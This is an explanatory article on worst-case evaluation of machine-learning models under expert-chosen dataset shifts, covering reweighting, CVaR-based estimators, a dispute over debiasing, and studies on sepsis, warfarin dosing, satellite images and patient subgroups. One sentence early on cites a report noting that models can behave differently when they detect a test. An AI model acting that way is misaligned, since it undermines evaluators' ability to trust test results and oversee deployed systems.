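# Worst-case AI safety testing over expert-chosen covariate shifts

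## What dataset shift is and how worst-case testing works

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on held-out data, which comes from the same collection as the training data but wasn't used in training. A low error rate on this data is good evidence about new cases only if they come from the same source in the same proportions, and often they don't. A dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the test data and that of the data the model receives in use. Worst-case testing over expert-chosen shifts is one way to prepare for such differences before release. People who know the setting name the variables whose distribution may change, such as patients' age or the language of requests. A statistical procedure then finds the highest average error the model could have under any change of that kind, up to a stated size.

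Cross-validation and the bootstrap, the standard ways of checking a test score, do not help with this. They re-divide or resample a single dataset, so they measure how much the score would vary with another sample from the same source. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) points out that they do not account for differences between that source and the place of deployment. Such differences are common. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that a company trains on users in the United States and then extends to countries where people have different tastes.

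Chatbot requests drift as well. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, worked from a public collection of about a million real queries to OpenAI models. They fine-tuned three small open models on English prompts from one period, user group or region, and tried them on prompts from another. The opponent each time was the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the new prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Across time, the mismatched model lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Across user groups it lost about 87% and won 2%, and across regions it lost 88% and won 1%. (The abstract's "73% average loss" is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality.)

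Of the three shifts, the one between user groups was the smallest by the paper's main measure of prompt similarity, but it caused the model to lose about twice as many additional comparisons as the shift over time. The experiment's design probably explains part of this gap, since the opponent's training data for the time shift also included the earlier months. Still, the distance between two sets of inputs seems a poor guide to how much a model's performance will drop from one to the other.

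Dataset shift is only one reason that test results can fail to predict how a model behaves in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. Rearranging the test data would not fix either problem.

### Three kinds of shift

The distribution of cases, each an input $x$ with its correct output $y$, factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. The factor $p(x)$ describes how common each input is, and $p(y \mid x)$ which output is correct for it.

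In a **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. The images look different in the dark, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

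A **conditional shift** is a change in how one variable depends on others. For example, two hospitals may treat the same sort of patients, but doctors at one order a certain blood test for nearly every elderly patient with a fever, while doctors at the other seldom do. When the variable is one of the model's inputs, as the test order is here, the conditional shift is also a covariate shift, but a narrower one, because only the doctors' ordering habits change.

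An **outcome shift** is a change in how inputs relate to correct outputs or to harm. For example, if a medical society lowers the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure, "healthy" is no longer the right answer for some patient records, even though the records haven't changed. Hodge and colleagues call this a concept shift.

A tester can still use old data after a covariate shift, because the answers in the old test set are still correct and only the proportions of cases are wrong. After an outcome shift, some of the answers are wrong too, so the tester can't work out the new error rate from the old cases alone.

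### Loss and reweighting

A loss function $\ell$ assigns a number to each prediction according to how bad it is. The simplest version gives 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The expected loss of a model $M$ is its average over a distribution $P$,

$$R(P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(M(x), y)\big],$$

and testers estimate it by averaging the loss over their test cases.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 requests to a language model, 800 are in English and 200 are in other languages. The model fails on 1% of the English requests (8 failures) and 6% of the others (12 failures), so its overall failure rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

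Now suppose the developer expects an even split between English and other languages after release. The developer can estimate the new failure rate by reweighting the existing results, without collecting new data. English falls from 80% to 50% of requests, so each English request counts $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ times. Other languages rise from 20% to 50%, so each of their requests counts $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ times. The 8 English failures now count as 5 and the 12 others as 30, which gives 35 failures in 1,000 requests, or 3.5%.

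Statisticians call this importance weighting, and the weight is a density ratio: how common an input is under the new distribution $Q$, divided by how common it was in the test data, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out why it works:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\ell(M(x),y)\big] = \int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(M(x),y)\,p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,dx\,dy = \int \ell(M(x),y)\,q(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(M(x),y)\big].$$

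The old $p(x)$ cancels, leaving the expected loss under the new distribution. The last step is valid only if $p(y \mid x)$ is the same under both distributions, which covariate shift assumes.

Because the language example reweights only by language, it also assumes that the mix of requests within each language group stays the same. If the 200 non-English requests were mostly Spanish and the new users write mostly in Swahili, the 6% figure may not apply to them.

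Reweighting also cannot reach beyond the support of the test data, the range of cases that occur in it, because the ratio is undefined where $p(x)$ is zero. *Stratified Learning* (2021) lists sufficient support as a precondition of the method. In a medical example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

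Weighted estimates can be unreliable even when the test set includes a few examples of the inputs that will become common. If only 10 of 1,000 test requests are in Swahili but half of real requests will be, each of the 10 gets a weight of 50, and one more or one fewer failure among them moves the estimate by five percentage points. Kimura and Hino describe the plain method as unstable on small samples. The usual remedies shrink the large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

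### The worst case over a set of distributions

Reweighting gives the expected loss for one known destination. Yu and colleagues sort methods of evaluation by how much testers have from the destination: cases with correct answers, cases without them, or nothing. With labelled cases a tester can simply measure, and with unlabelled ones there is at least a new distribution to compare with. Worst-case testing is for the tester who has nothing. In place of a single $Q$ it takes a whole collection of distributions, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, and looks for the one under which the fixed model does worst. The expected loss there is the worst-case risk:

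$$R_{\mathcal{U}} = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(M(x), y)\big].$$

(The symbol $\sup$ can be read as "the highest value of".) The result depends heavily on $\mathcal{U}$. If the set contains only the test distribution, the worst case is the ordinary average. If it contains every distribution over the test cases, any model that fails even one test case gets a failure rate of 100%, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on that case. A useful set needs limits on what may change and by how much.

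Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, supply both. The tester picks the chosen variables $W$ (their own letter for them is $Z$) and a share $\alpha$. The uncertainty set then contains every distribution of $W$ that describes some part of the test data making up at least the fraction $\alpha$ of the whole:

$$P_W = a\,Q_W + (1-a)\,Q'_W \quad \text{for some } a \ge \alpha.$$

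Here $Q'_W$ is whatever is left over. Put differently, no value of $W$ may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was. With a share of 20% the ceiling is five times, so a smaller share allows a larger shift. (Other measures of size, such as f-divergences and transport distances, give sets of other shapes.)

To find the worst group, the tester first needs the conditional loss, the model's average loss among cases with the same value of the chosen variables: $\mu(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(M(x),y) \mid W = w]$. In the example it is 1% for English and 6% for the rest. The worst group fills up from the top, taking the cases with the highest conditional loss first, until it makes up the fraction $\alpha$ of the data. The average over that group is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which people who manage investment portfolios use to describe their worst outcomes. Li and colleagues give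 three equal expressions for it:

$$\sup_{Q_W} \mathbb{E}_{Q_W}[\mu(W)] \;=\; \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(W)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\} \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F^{-1}(1-t)\,dt.$$

The left side is the search over groups. The right side is the average of the worst fraction, where $F^{-1}(1-t)$ is the level of conditional loss that only a fraction $t$ of the data exceeds. The middle expression makes the computation manageable because it replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one number, the threshold $\eta$. It counts only the loss above $\eta$ (the subscript $+$ turns negative values into zero), and the total is minimized over $\eta$.

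For the worst 20%, the best threshold is 1%. A fifth of the requests exceed it by 5 points, which averages to 1 point over the whole test set; dividing by 0.2 gives 5, and adding the threshold back gives 6%. Other shares work the same way:

| Share α | Worst group | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | all requests | 2% |
| 40% | all 200 non-English requests and 200 English ones | 3.5% |
| 20% | the 200 non-English requests | 6% |
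| 10% | any 100 of the non-English requests | 6% |

The 40% row matches the earlier even split because its group is also evenly split. Below 20%, the failure rate stays at 6%, but the model could do worse on some groups. Language is the only variable in $W$, so the procedure cannot distinguish one non-English request from another. A test that also included topic might find a 15% failure rate on non-English medical questions.

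Li and colleagues suggest that testers can often choose $\alpha$ from first principles, for instance by requiring the model to do well on every group of at least 20%. Testers can also set the highest loss they would accept and find the smallest share at which the model still meets it. If the developer in the example will accept 3%, that share is 50%, which is too large to be reassuring.

Averaging the worst 20% of individual requests, without using the conditional loss, doesn't distinguish between models with the same overall failure rate. That group of 200 would contain all 20 failures, for a failure rate of 10%, and the worst 2% would have a failure rate of 100%. Every model that fails on 2% of its requests gets these same two numbers, wherever its failures lie. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) makes the general point that CVaR on the raw loss is too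 conservative for this purpose, because noise in single outcomes inflates it.

One more ingredient allows for conditional shifts. Suppose that people who write in other languages also ask more medical questions. A group with more of their requests will then contain more medical questions too, and the tester cannot tell which change did the damage. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore add fixed variables $Z$, whose distribution has to stay as it is in the test data. Let $h(W,Z)$, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of cases with given values that goes into the worst group, and let $\mu(W,Z)$ be the conditional loss given both sets of variables. With $\alpha$ as the share (they write it $1-\alpha$), the worst-case risk becomes

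$$\sup_{h}\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z) \mid Z\big] = \alpha.$$

The constraint makes the procedure take the same fraction of every topic, so the proportion of medical questions stays the same and only the mix of languages within each topic can change. If no variables are held fixed and $W$ contains all the inputs, the formula covers covariate shift in general.

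### Testing a model and training one

Most research on worst cases of this kind has been about training. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) the developer looks for the model whose worst-case risk is lowest,

$$\min_{M}\;\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(M(x),y)\big],$$

or, as *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) has it, optimises against the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set", which is another name for the uncertainty set. Robust evaluation drops the $\min$. The model is finished, and the aim is to find out how bad its worst case is. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) draws the same line, and so do Li and colleagues.

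Evaluation requires a more accurate estimate of the worst-case risk than training does. A training method can use a loose upper bound, as long as lowering the bound produces a better model. But if an evaluator reports a loose bound, a hospital may reject a model that was good enough. Subbaswamy and colleagues noted in 2021 that estimating the worst-case risk accurately had received little attention, although people had for years trained models to minimize it.

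Evaluation is also easier than robust training in other ways. Li and colleagues write that robust training often produces overly conservative models and does not scale to the large networks now in use. The training method closest to their test has to solve a problem with $n^2$ variables at every step, for $n$ data points. Their test works on any model, however its developers trained it. It also suits outside reviewers, who usually cannot retrain the model.

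### Who decides what may change

The procedure takes $W$, $Z$ and $\alpha$ as given. For the same model and test set, it might return 6% when the chosen variable is language and 2.1% when it is the hour of the day, and both calculations would be correct. This leaves open who should decide what may change, and whether the result helps a developer or regulator predict how the model will perform in use.

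Experts, such as clinicians or the people who run the service, can choose which variables shift and by how much. Another approach is to let the distribution of every variable shift at once, within some overall distance from the test data. Some researchers prefer concrete shifts, and measure the model on data from other hospitals, countries or years, or on test cases they have deliberately altered. Others search for failures as an attacker would, which AI companies call red-teaming. The testers write inputs for a particular system and keep changing them until something breaks.

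## Worst-case groups within attributes chosen by experts

One reason to search for the worst case over variables that experts choose is that the search needs only the existing test set. A developer who wants to know how a model would perform at other hospitals could collect data there, but that is expensive, and the developer may learn less from it than hoped. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that if nobody can fully describe how a new dataset differs from the old one, a model's score on it supports only limited conclusions about how the model would perform elsewhere. Some data cannot be collected at all. For example, a lender cannot ethically force its customers to change their spending habits to see how a loan-approval model's error rate changes.

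Experts also know what will stay the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the search on a real diagnostic model. When they let the distribution of its features shift freely, at a share of 60%, the worst group had a very different age profile from the hospital's patients. That group is no use for predicting what happens if doctors start ordering more blood tests, because ordering more tests doesn't change patients' ages. When they let only test ordering shift, the worst group had roughly the same age profile as the hospital's patients.

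The results are also easier to interpret. A description of the worst group, such as certain patients with certain test orders, can go into what Subbaswamy and colleagues call a "warning label" for the model's users. Li and colleagues complain that the uncertainty sets in most work on robust training are chosen for mathematical convenience and are often difficult to interpret.

The experts only have to name variables, not groups. The worst groups are often defined by several variables together. Li and colleagues found that the error of a model for dosing warfarin, a common blood thinner, varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either alone. With dozens of variables, there are too many combinations for experts to list in advance, so a search has to find the worst ones.

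### Holding some variables fixed

Besides the chosen variables $W$ and the fixed variables $Z$, Subbaswamy and colleagues put everything else in a third set, $V$. The distribution of the test data then splits into three factors,

$$P(V \mid W,Z)\;P(W \mid Z)\;P(Z),$$

and the test replaces the middle factor, $P(W \mid Z)$, with the worst $Q(W \mid Z)$ it can find. To study doctors' ordering habits, $W$ is whether a test was ordered and $Z$ is whatever doctors go by when they order it. The remaining variables, such as the other measurements on the patient, may become more or less common overall, but only as a consequence of the change in $W$.

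A made-up hospital with 1,000 patients shows what the constraint does. The model's errors depend on a patient's age and on whether a doctor ordered a test. The tester looks for the 40% of patients on whom the model does worst, first with nothing fixed and then with age fixed.

| Patients | Number | Error rate | In the worst 40%, nothing fixed | In the worst 40%, age fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, tested | 250 | 12% | 250 | 200 |
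| Older, not tested | 250 | 4% | 100 | 0 |
| Younger, tested | 50 | 6% | 50 | 50 |
| Younger, not tested | 450 | 2% | 0 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.2% | 9.25% | 7.5% |

With nothing fixed, seven-eighths of the worst group are older patients, so the 9.25% mixes the effect of testing with the effect of age. Fixing age keeps the share of older patients at one half, the same as in the hospital, so the 7.5% reflects only a change in who gets tested.

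This interpretation depends on $Z$ containing the right variables. Suppose doctors also order the test when they see a fever, and fever isn't in $Z$. A group with more test orders will then contain more feverish patients, so the tester is again studying a change in patients rather than a change in policy. Subbaswamy and colleagues give a formal condition under which a shift in $P(W \mid Z)$ is the same as a change of policy. Roughly, $Z$ must include enough variables to account for any common cause of $W$ and the things that $W$ affects. So the experts are making a causal claim when they choose $Z$, and they usually can't check it with the test set.

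The search over groups becomes computable through the same kind of dual formula as for ordinary CVaR. Give each value $z$ of the fixed variables a price $\eta(z)$ for admitting a case to the worst group. With $h$ as the fraction of cases admitted, the constrained problem turns into

$$\inf_{\eta}\;\sup_{h}\;\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\,(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z))\big]+\mathbb{E}_P[\eta(Z)]\Big\}.$$

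For given prices the best $h$ is obvious: admit every case whose conditional loss exceeds its price, and no others. That leaves

$$R_\alpha=\inf_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\eta(Z)+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z)\big)_+\Big].$$

Because the original problem is linear, the two values are equal. The only difference from the CVaR formula is that the threshold depends on $Z$. For each kind of patient, the best threshold is the conditional loss that the worst fraction $\alpha$ of those patients reach. In the table, it is 12% for older patients and 2% for younger ones. The expression inside the expectation averages 12% among older patients and 3% among younger ones. Each group makes up half the hospital's patients, so the total is again 7.5%.

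### Estimating the worst group from test cases

In real data, the tester sees one loss per patient, usually a 0 or a 1, and never observes the conditional loss, which is the average loss over all patients with the same values of $W$ and $Z$. The tester has to estimate that average with a fitted model, which will be somewhat wrong. Subbaswamy and colleagues deal with this as follows.

1. Split the test data into $K$ parts, or folds (they used ten in their main experiment).
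2. Set one fold aside. On the others, fit a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts the loss from $W$ and $Z$. Any regression method will do if it is accurate enough.
3. On the same folds, fit the threshold $\hat\eta$ by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of a quantity, here of $\hat\mu$ given $Z$.
4. For each case $i$ in the fold set aside, compute $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\eta_i$, and let $\hat h_i=1$ if $\hat\mu_i>\hat\eta_i$ and 0 otherwise. The cases with $\hat h_i=1$ form the estimated worst group.
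5. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, and average over all $n$ cases:

$$\hat R_\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat\eta_i+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}(\hat\mu_i-\hat\eta_i)_+ +\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\hat h_i\,(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)\Big].$$

The first two terms are a plug-in estimate, meaning the dual formula with estimates in place of the true functions. The last term corrects this estimate by comparing predicted losses with actual losses, $\ell_i$, inside the selected group. If $\hat\mu$ is two points too high there, the correction subtracts two points on average. Cross-fitting fits the estimates on some folds and scores them on another, so no prediction is scored on a case used to fit it.

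Subbaswamy and colleagues claim that the error of $\hat R_\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rate for a simple average, even if the errors of $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\eta$ shrink only slightly faster than $n^{-1/3}$. They also give confidence intervals, which widen as the share gets smaller because fewer cases remain in the group. A more worrying problem at small shares is that regression methods smooth their predictions, so they can miss a rare pocket of high loss and underestimate the worst-case risk.

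### Core attributes and the robustness certificate

Li and colleagues have no fixed variables, only $W$, which they call the "core attributes". An earlier conference version of their paper used a plug-in estimate. The current version corrects it, and for each fold the estimate is

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_k\big(\hat\mu(W)-\eta\big)_+\Big\}+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_k\Big[\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(W)\ge\hat q\}\,\big(\ell-\hat\mu(W)\big)\Big],$$

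where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over the cases set aside, $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\hat q$ is the threshold estimated on the other folds. The threshold requires only the attributes of cases and not their correct outputs, so a developer can estimate it from cheap unlabelled data.

They also prove a finite-sample bound that applies even when $W$ is as large as an image or a text and a deep network predicts the loss. The bound depends on the network only through how well it predicts losses on new cases. However, the bound is loose. One term shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times the data, and a factor of $2/\alpha$, which is 40 at a share of 5%, multiplies the whole bound.

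The share is hard to choose, so Li and colleagues suggest basing it on a group that people already care about. If a hospital wants a dosing model to work for patients aged 50 or over of every race, the tester can find the smallest of these groups and use its share of the patients, which is 5% in the warfarin data. The guarantee then covers every group of that size, including groups the tester did not name.

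The smallest share at which a model still meets a given limit on its loss, $\bar\ell$, is what Li and colleagues call its certificate of robustness:

$$\alpha^{*}=\inf\{\alpha : R_\alpha\le\bar\ell\}.$$

A smaller certificate is better because it covers smaller groups. A certificate of 10% means that every group that can be described by $W$ and makes up more than 10% of the data has an acceptable average loss. Since $R_\alpha$ never increases as $\alpha$ grows, bisection between 0 and 1 finds $\alpha^*$ quickly.

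"Certificate" is a strong word for this number, which comes from the plug-in estimate without the correction, has sampling error, and covers nothing outside $W$ or the support of the test data. Setting a share also doesn't, alone, ensure that the worst group resembles any real hospital or user base.

### Whether the earlier estimator is debiased

Li and colleagues dispute whether the 2021 estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues is debiased, which affects how far the method should be trusted. An estimator is debiased if small errors in its fitted parts cancel, leaving only much smaller, second-order errors in the result. Li and colleagues write that the 2021 estimator "does not appear debiased" and that the proof is incorrect. They argue that the method treats the threshold as a separately fitted quantity, like the conditional loss, and so would need protection against errors in both. They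 also object that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of an optimum, although the formula contains no optimisation.

The charge is possible to check by hand. Leave out $Z$ for simplicity, and let $\mu_0$ and $\eta_0$ be the true conditional loss and the true threshold. Since $(\mu-\eta)_+$ equals $\mathbf 1\{\mu\ge\eta\}(\mu-\eta)$, the fitted loss cancels out of the estimator except where it decides who is in the group, and the expected value of the estimate is

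$$T(\mu,\eta)=\eta+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{\mu(W)\ge\eta\}\,(\mu_0(W)-\eta)\big].$$

Take the threshold first. With $\mu=\mu_0$, this is the function that $\eta_0$ minimises, and its derivative there is

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial\eta}\Big|_{\mu_0,\eta_0}=1-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,P\big(\mu_0(W)\ge\eta_0\big)=0,$$

because exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of cases lies above the threshold, provided that no lump of cases sits right on it.

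For the conditional loss, let the fitted function be off by a small amount, $\mu_0+r\delta$. This can move a case into or out of the group only if its true loss is within $r|\delta|$ of the threshold, and each such case changes the sum by at most $r|\delta|$. The total change is therefore at most

$$\tfrac{r}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\delta|\,\mathbf 1\{0<|\mu_0-\eta_0|\le r|\delta|\}\big],$$

which vanishes faster than $r$ because fewer and fewer cases lie that close. So this derivative is zero as well.

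Suppose, for example, that conditional losses are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and the share is 20%. The true threshold is then 8% and the true worst-case risk is 9%. A threshold fitted one percentage point too low gives an estimate of 9.25%, and one fitted half a point too low gives 9.06%. If $\hat\mu$ is one point too high for everybody, a plug-in estimate with its own best threshold gives 10%, while the corrected estimate, with the threshold left at 8%, gives 8.75%. If $\hat\mu$ is half a point too high, the corrected estimate gives 8.94%. Halving the error in the threshold or in $\hat\mu$ cuts the error in the corrected estimate to a quarter, as expected when the first derivative is zero.

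Li and colleagues seem to be wrong on the central point, because the 2021 estimator is debiased when no cluster of cases falls exactly at the threshold. Their own theorem supports this, since both papers reach the same formula for the limiting variance when there are no fixed variables. Both estimators also use the same correction, and differ only in that Li and colleagues minimise over the threshold again on the held-out fold. The complaint about the proof has more merit. Danskin's theorem does look out of place, and the published derivation treats a yes-or-no selection as if it changed smoothly. Its conclusion still holds because the problematic term averages to zero.

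The proviso about lumps fails whenever $W$ contains only yes-or-no variables. In the hospital table, half of the older patients have a conditional loss of exactly 12%, which is also their threshold. Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding random noise to the predicted losses, which changes the target by no more than the size of the noise. The noise in their experiment was at most 0.00001. That satisfies the theorem in the limit, but with so little noise the errors become second-order only once the fits are accurate to about the same scale, which they won't be with a test set of 10,000 patients.

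A tester can guard against this by checking the size of the selected group. If the group makes up exactly the fraction $\alpha$ within every value of $Z$, the threshold drops out of the formula and the estimate is the average loss of the selected cases. Apart from sampling noise, this estimate can be too low but not too high, because a worse group may exist. *AFISP Package*, the documentation of a later tool built on the method, describes a plot that compares requested and actual group sizes for this purpose.

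### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency-department encounters over four years at Hospital A, 2.1% of which involved sepsis. They set aside 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained two random forests (averages of many decision trees) on the rest. They trained one with ordinary methods and the other with weights that made lab orders appear almost unrelated to illness and demographics, so that it would rely less on doctors' ordering habits.

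They put test orders in $W$, and sepsis status, age and gender in $Z$. This assumes that test ordering depends on illness and demographics but not separately on vital signs. The assumption fits their diagram of how the data arose, but it is debatable whether doctors order tests this way.

Subbaswamy and colleagues checked the method against a second hospital in the same network. Hospital B's patients were similar in age and gender to Hospital A's, but its doctors ordered tests for lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. In Hospital A's data, the worst group had the same 23% ordering rate at a share of 0.39. The ordinary model's actual accuracy at Hospital B was about equal to its estimated worst-case accuracy at that share, and well within the 95% confidence interval.

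The agreement is encouraging, but the check was easier than it may look. Choosing the share required knowing Hospital B's ordering rate, which a reviewer preparing for an unknown hospital would not have, and a match at one hospital is weak evidence about the risk of deployed models. The model's accuracy also fell only slightly even with twice as many tests, so many methods would have come close to the right number. Sepsis was also more common at Hospital B (2.8% against 2.1%). A model that never diagnosed sepsis would lose 0.7 percentage points of accuracy between the two hospitals for that reason alone, so some of the observed drop may have nothing to do with ordering.

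The study's practical uses don't depend on that match. Comparing the two models, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that the one trained to ignore ordering habits was more stable, with a statistically significant advantage at shares of 10% and below. They also compared the ordinary model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score that hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. On the ordinary model's own worst groups, at every share, it was still significantly more accurate than qSOFA. This comparison favours qSOFA, because the search picked cases that were bad for the model and not for the score. (With sepsis this rare, plain accuracy hides a lot, since a missed case of sepsis counts the same as a false alarm.)

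As the share shrank, the correlation between having sepsis and getting a test fell in the worst groups. Doctors at Hospital A ordered tests mostly for patients who looked ill, so the model had learned to treat a test order as a sign of sepsis. It would do worse at a hospital that tests nearly everyone, and a hospital can take this into account when deciding whether to use the model.

### Warfarin doses and satellite images

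The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. A study by an international consortium had found that a linear model predicted the dose better on average than more complicated models did. Li and colleagues later tested whether the linear model achieved this by doing worse for some groups. They compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees on data from 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the dose by trial and error.

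It didn't on this measure, since its worst-case loss stayed close to that of the other three models down to a share of 5%. But at that share all four did badly, with losses up to six times the average. The loss is the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a sixfold loss means a typical error about two and a half times as large.

This example barely involves expert choice, because $W$ contained every input the models had, including genetic markers and medical history. Li and colleagues call this decision extra conservative, but it also makes the sixfold figure harder to interpret. Some patients' doses may be hard for any model to predict from the recorded information, and a search over all the inputs will select those patients. That would explain why four quite different models all got worse together at least as well as a shared modelling flaw would.

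The comparison between models was more informative in the satellite-image study, where the task was to sort images into 62 kinds of building and land use. Li and colleagues had four models with nearly the same accuracy on images from 2013 and earlier, and asked which would do best on images from 2016 to 2018. Three were standard networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of these, DenseNet IRM, had a training objective meant to make it rely on patterns that hold across settings. The fourth came from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The chosen variables were the images' metadata, such as location, region, year and cloud cover, and in one version the correct label.

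| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 | Average loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

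A developer choosing by average loss on the older images would have picked DenseNet IRM. But the CLIP model had the lower worst-case loss on those images, by a margin that grew as the share shrank, and it later did best on every measure in the table. On the newer images as a whole, DenseNet IRM's average loss was only slightly higher than the CLIP model's (2.94 against 2.84). The gap was much larger in Africa, where every model was least accurate.

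Theory did not guarantee this success, because no reweighting of images from before 2014 can produce an image from 2016. The later test therefore lay outside the uncertainty set, and the worst-case figure was useful only for ranking the models. Li and colleagues included the CLIP model because earlier work had reported that it held up well under shifts, so the result, which comes from a comparison of four models, partly confirms what people already believed. The image models date from about 2017 to 2022, so their accuracies are now of historical interest, though the same ranking by worst-case loss could be tried on current models.

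### From a worst group to a list of patients

A worst group is a set of cases, so a doctor needs a description of it to know which patients to worry about. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to produce that description. Several of its authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The method, called AFISP (Algorithmic Framework for Identifying Subgroups with Performance disparities), uses the 2021 search to find a worst group, then uses a second algorithm to look for short rules that tell the group's members from everyone else. AFISP has no fixed variables, so it covers changes in who the patients are and not in how doctors treat them.

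They applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, built to resemble a system already in use at 19 hospitals. The test data were 60,998 encounters at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between 2016 and 2021. For $W$ they chose 91 features, including more than 80 other illnesses, age, sex, hospital size and how the patient arrived. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who deteriorates than to a random patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

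The model's AUROC was 0.986 over all patients and 0.919 in the worst 5%. They also trained a simpler model for comparison, and used its AUROC over all patients, 0.944, as the lowest acceptable level. The worst group fell below that level when it made up about 10% of patients or less, so they searched the worst 10% for rules and found 13 subgroups. Of these, the model did worst on the 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, where its AUROC was 0.81. Nine of the 13 subgroups involve more than one feature, so analysing one variable at a time would have missed them.

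SliceFinder was run to see what AFISP overlooks. In this comparison, it checked all 34,716 combinations of at most two features and flagged 748 subgroups, including all 13 from AFISP. Many of the 748 contain largely the same patients, and the 13 represent most of the 748 fairly well. In simulated data with one planted bad subgroup, SliceFinder found it in about 95% of runs and AFISP in about 83%. An exhaustive search is thus the safer choice when there are few enough features to allow it, but its running time rises steeply as features are added, much faster than AFISP's.

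AFISP searches for high conditional loss, and AUROC is not an average of individual losses, so the worst 5% by loss need not be the 5% with the lowest AUROC. The significance tests also appear to reuse the encounters from which the rules were derived, which makes the tiny p-values overstate the evidence. A low AUROC within a subgroup does not always indicate a fault in the model. Most of the subgroups consist of very ill people, and for any model, predicting which of them will get worse is harder than distinguishing them from the healthier majority. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that comparisons between subgroups can mislead without explicit assumptions about what causes the differences.

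Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the model with more and more patients from the weakest subgroup, holding the rest of the training data constant. With 2,000 of these patients, the model performed as well on the subgroup as on many of the others on the list, and its performance over all patients improved too. A good part of the subgroup's gap therefore came from a shortage of training data. It is not known whether the same holds for the other 12 subgroups, and none of the 13 has been checked on data from outside the Johns Hopkins network. Like any method that reweights existing data, AFISP misses groups that are absent from the test data.

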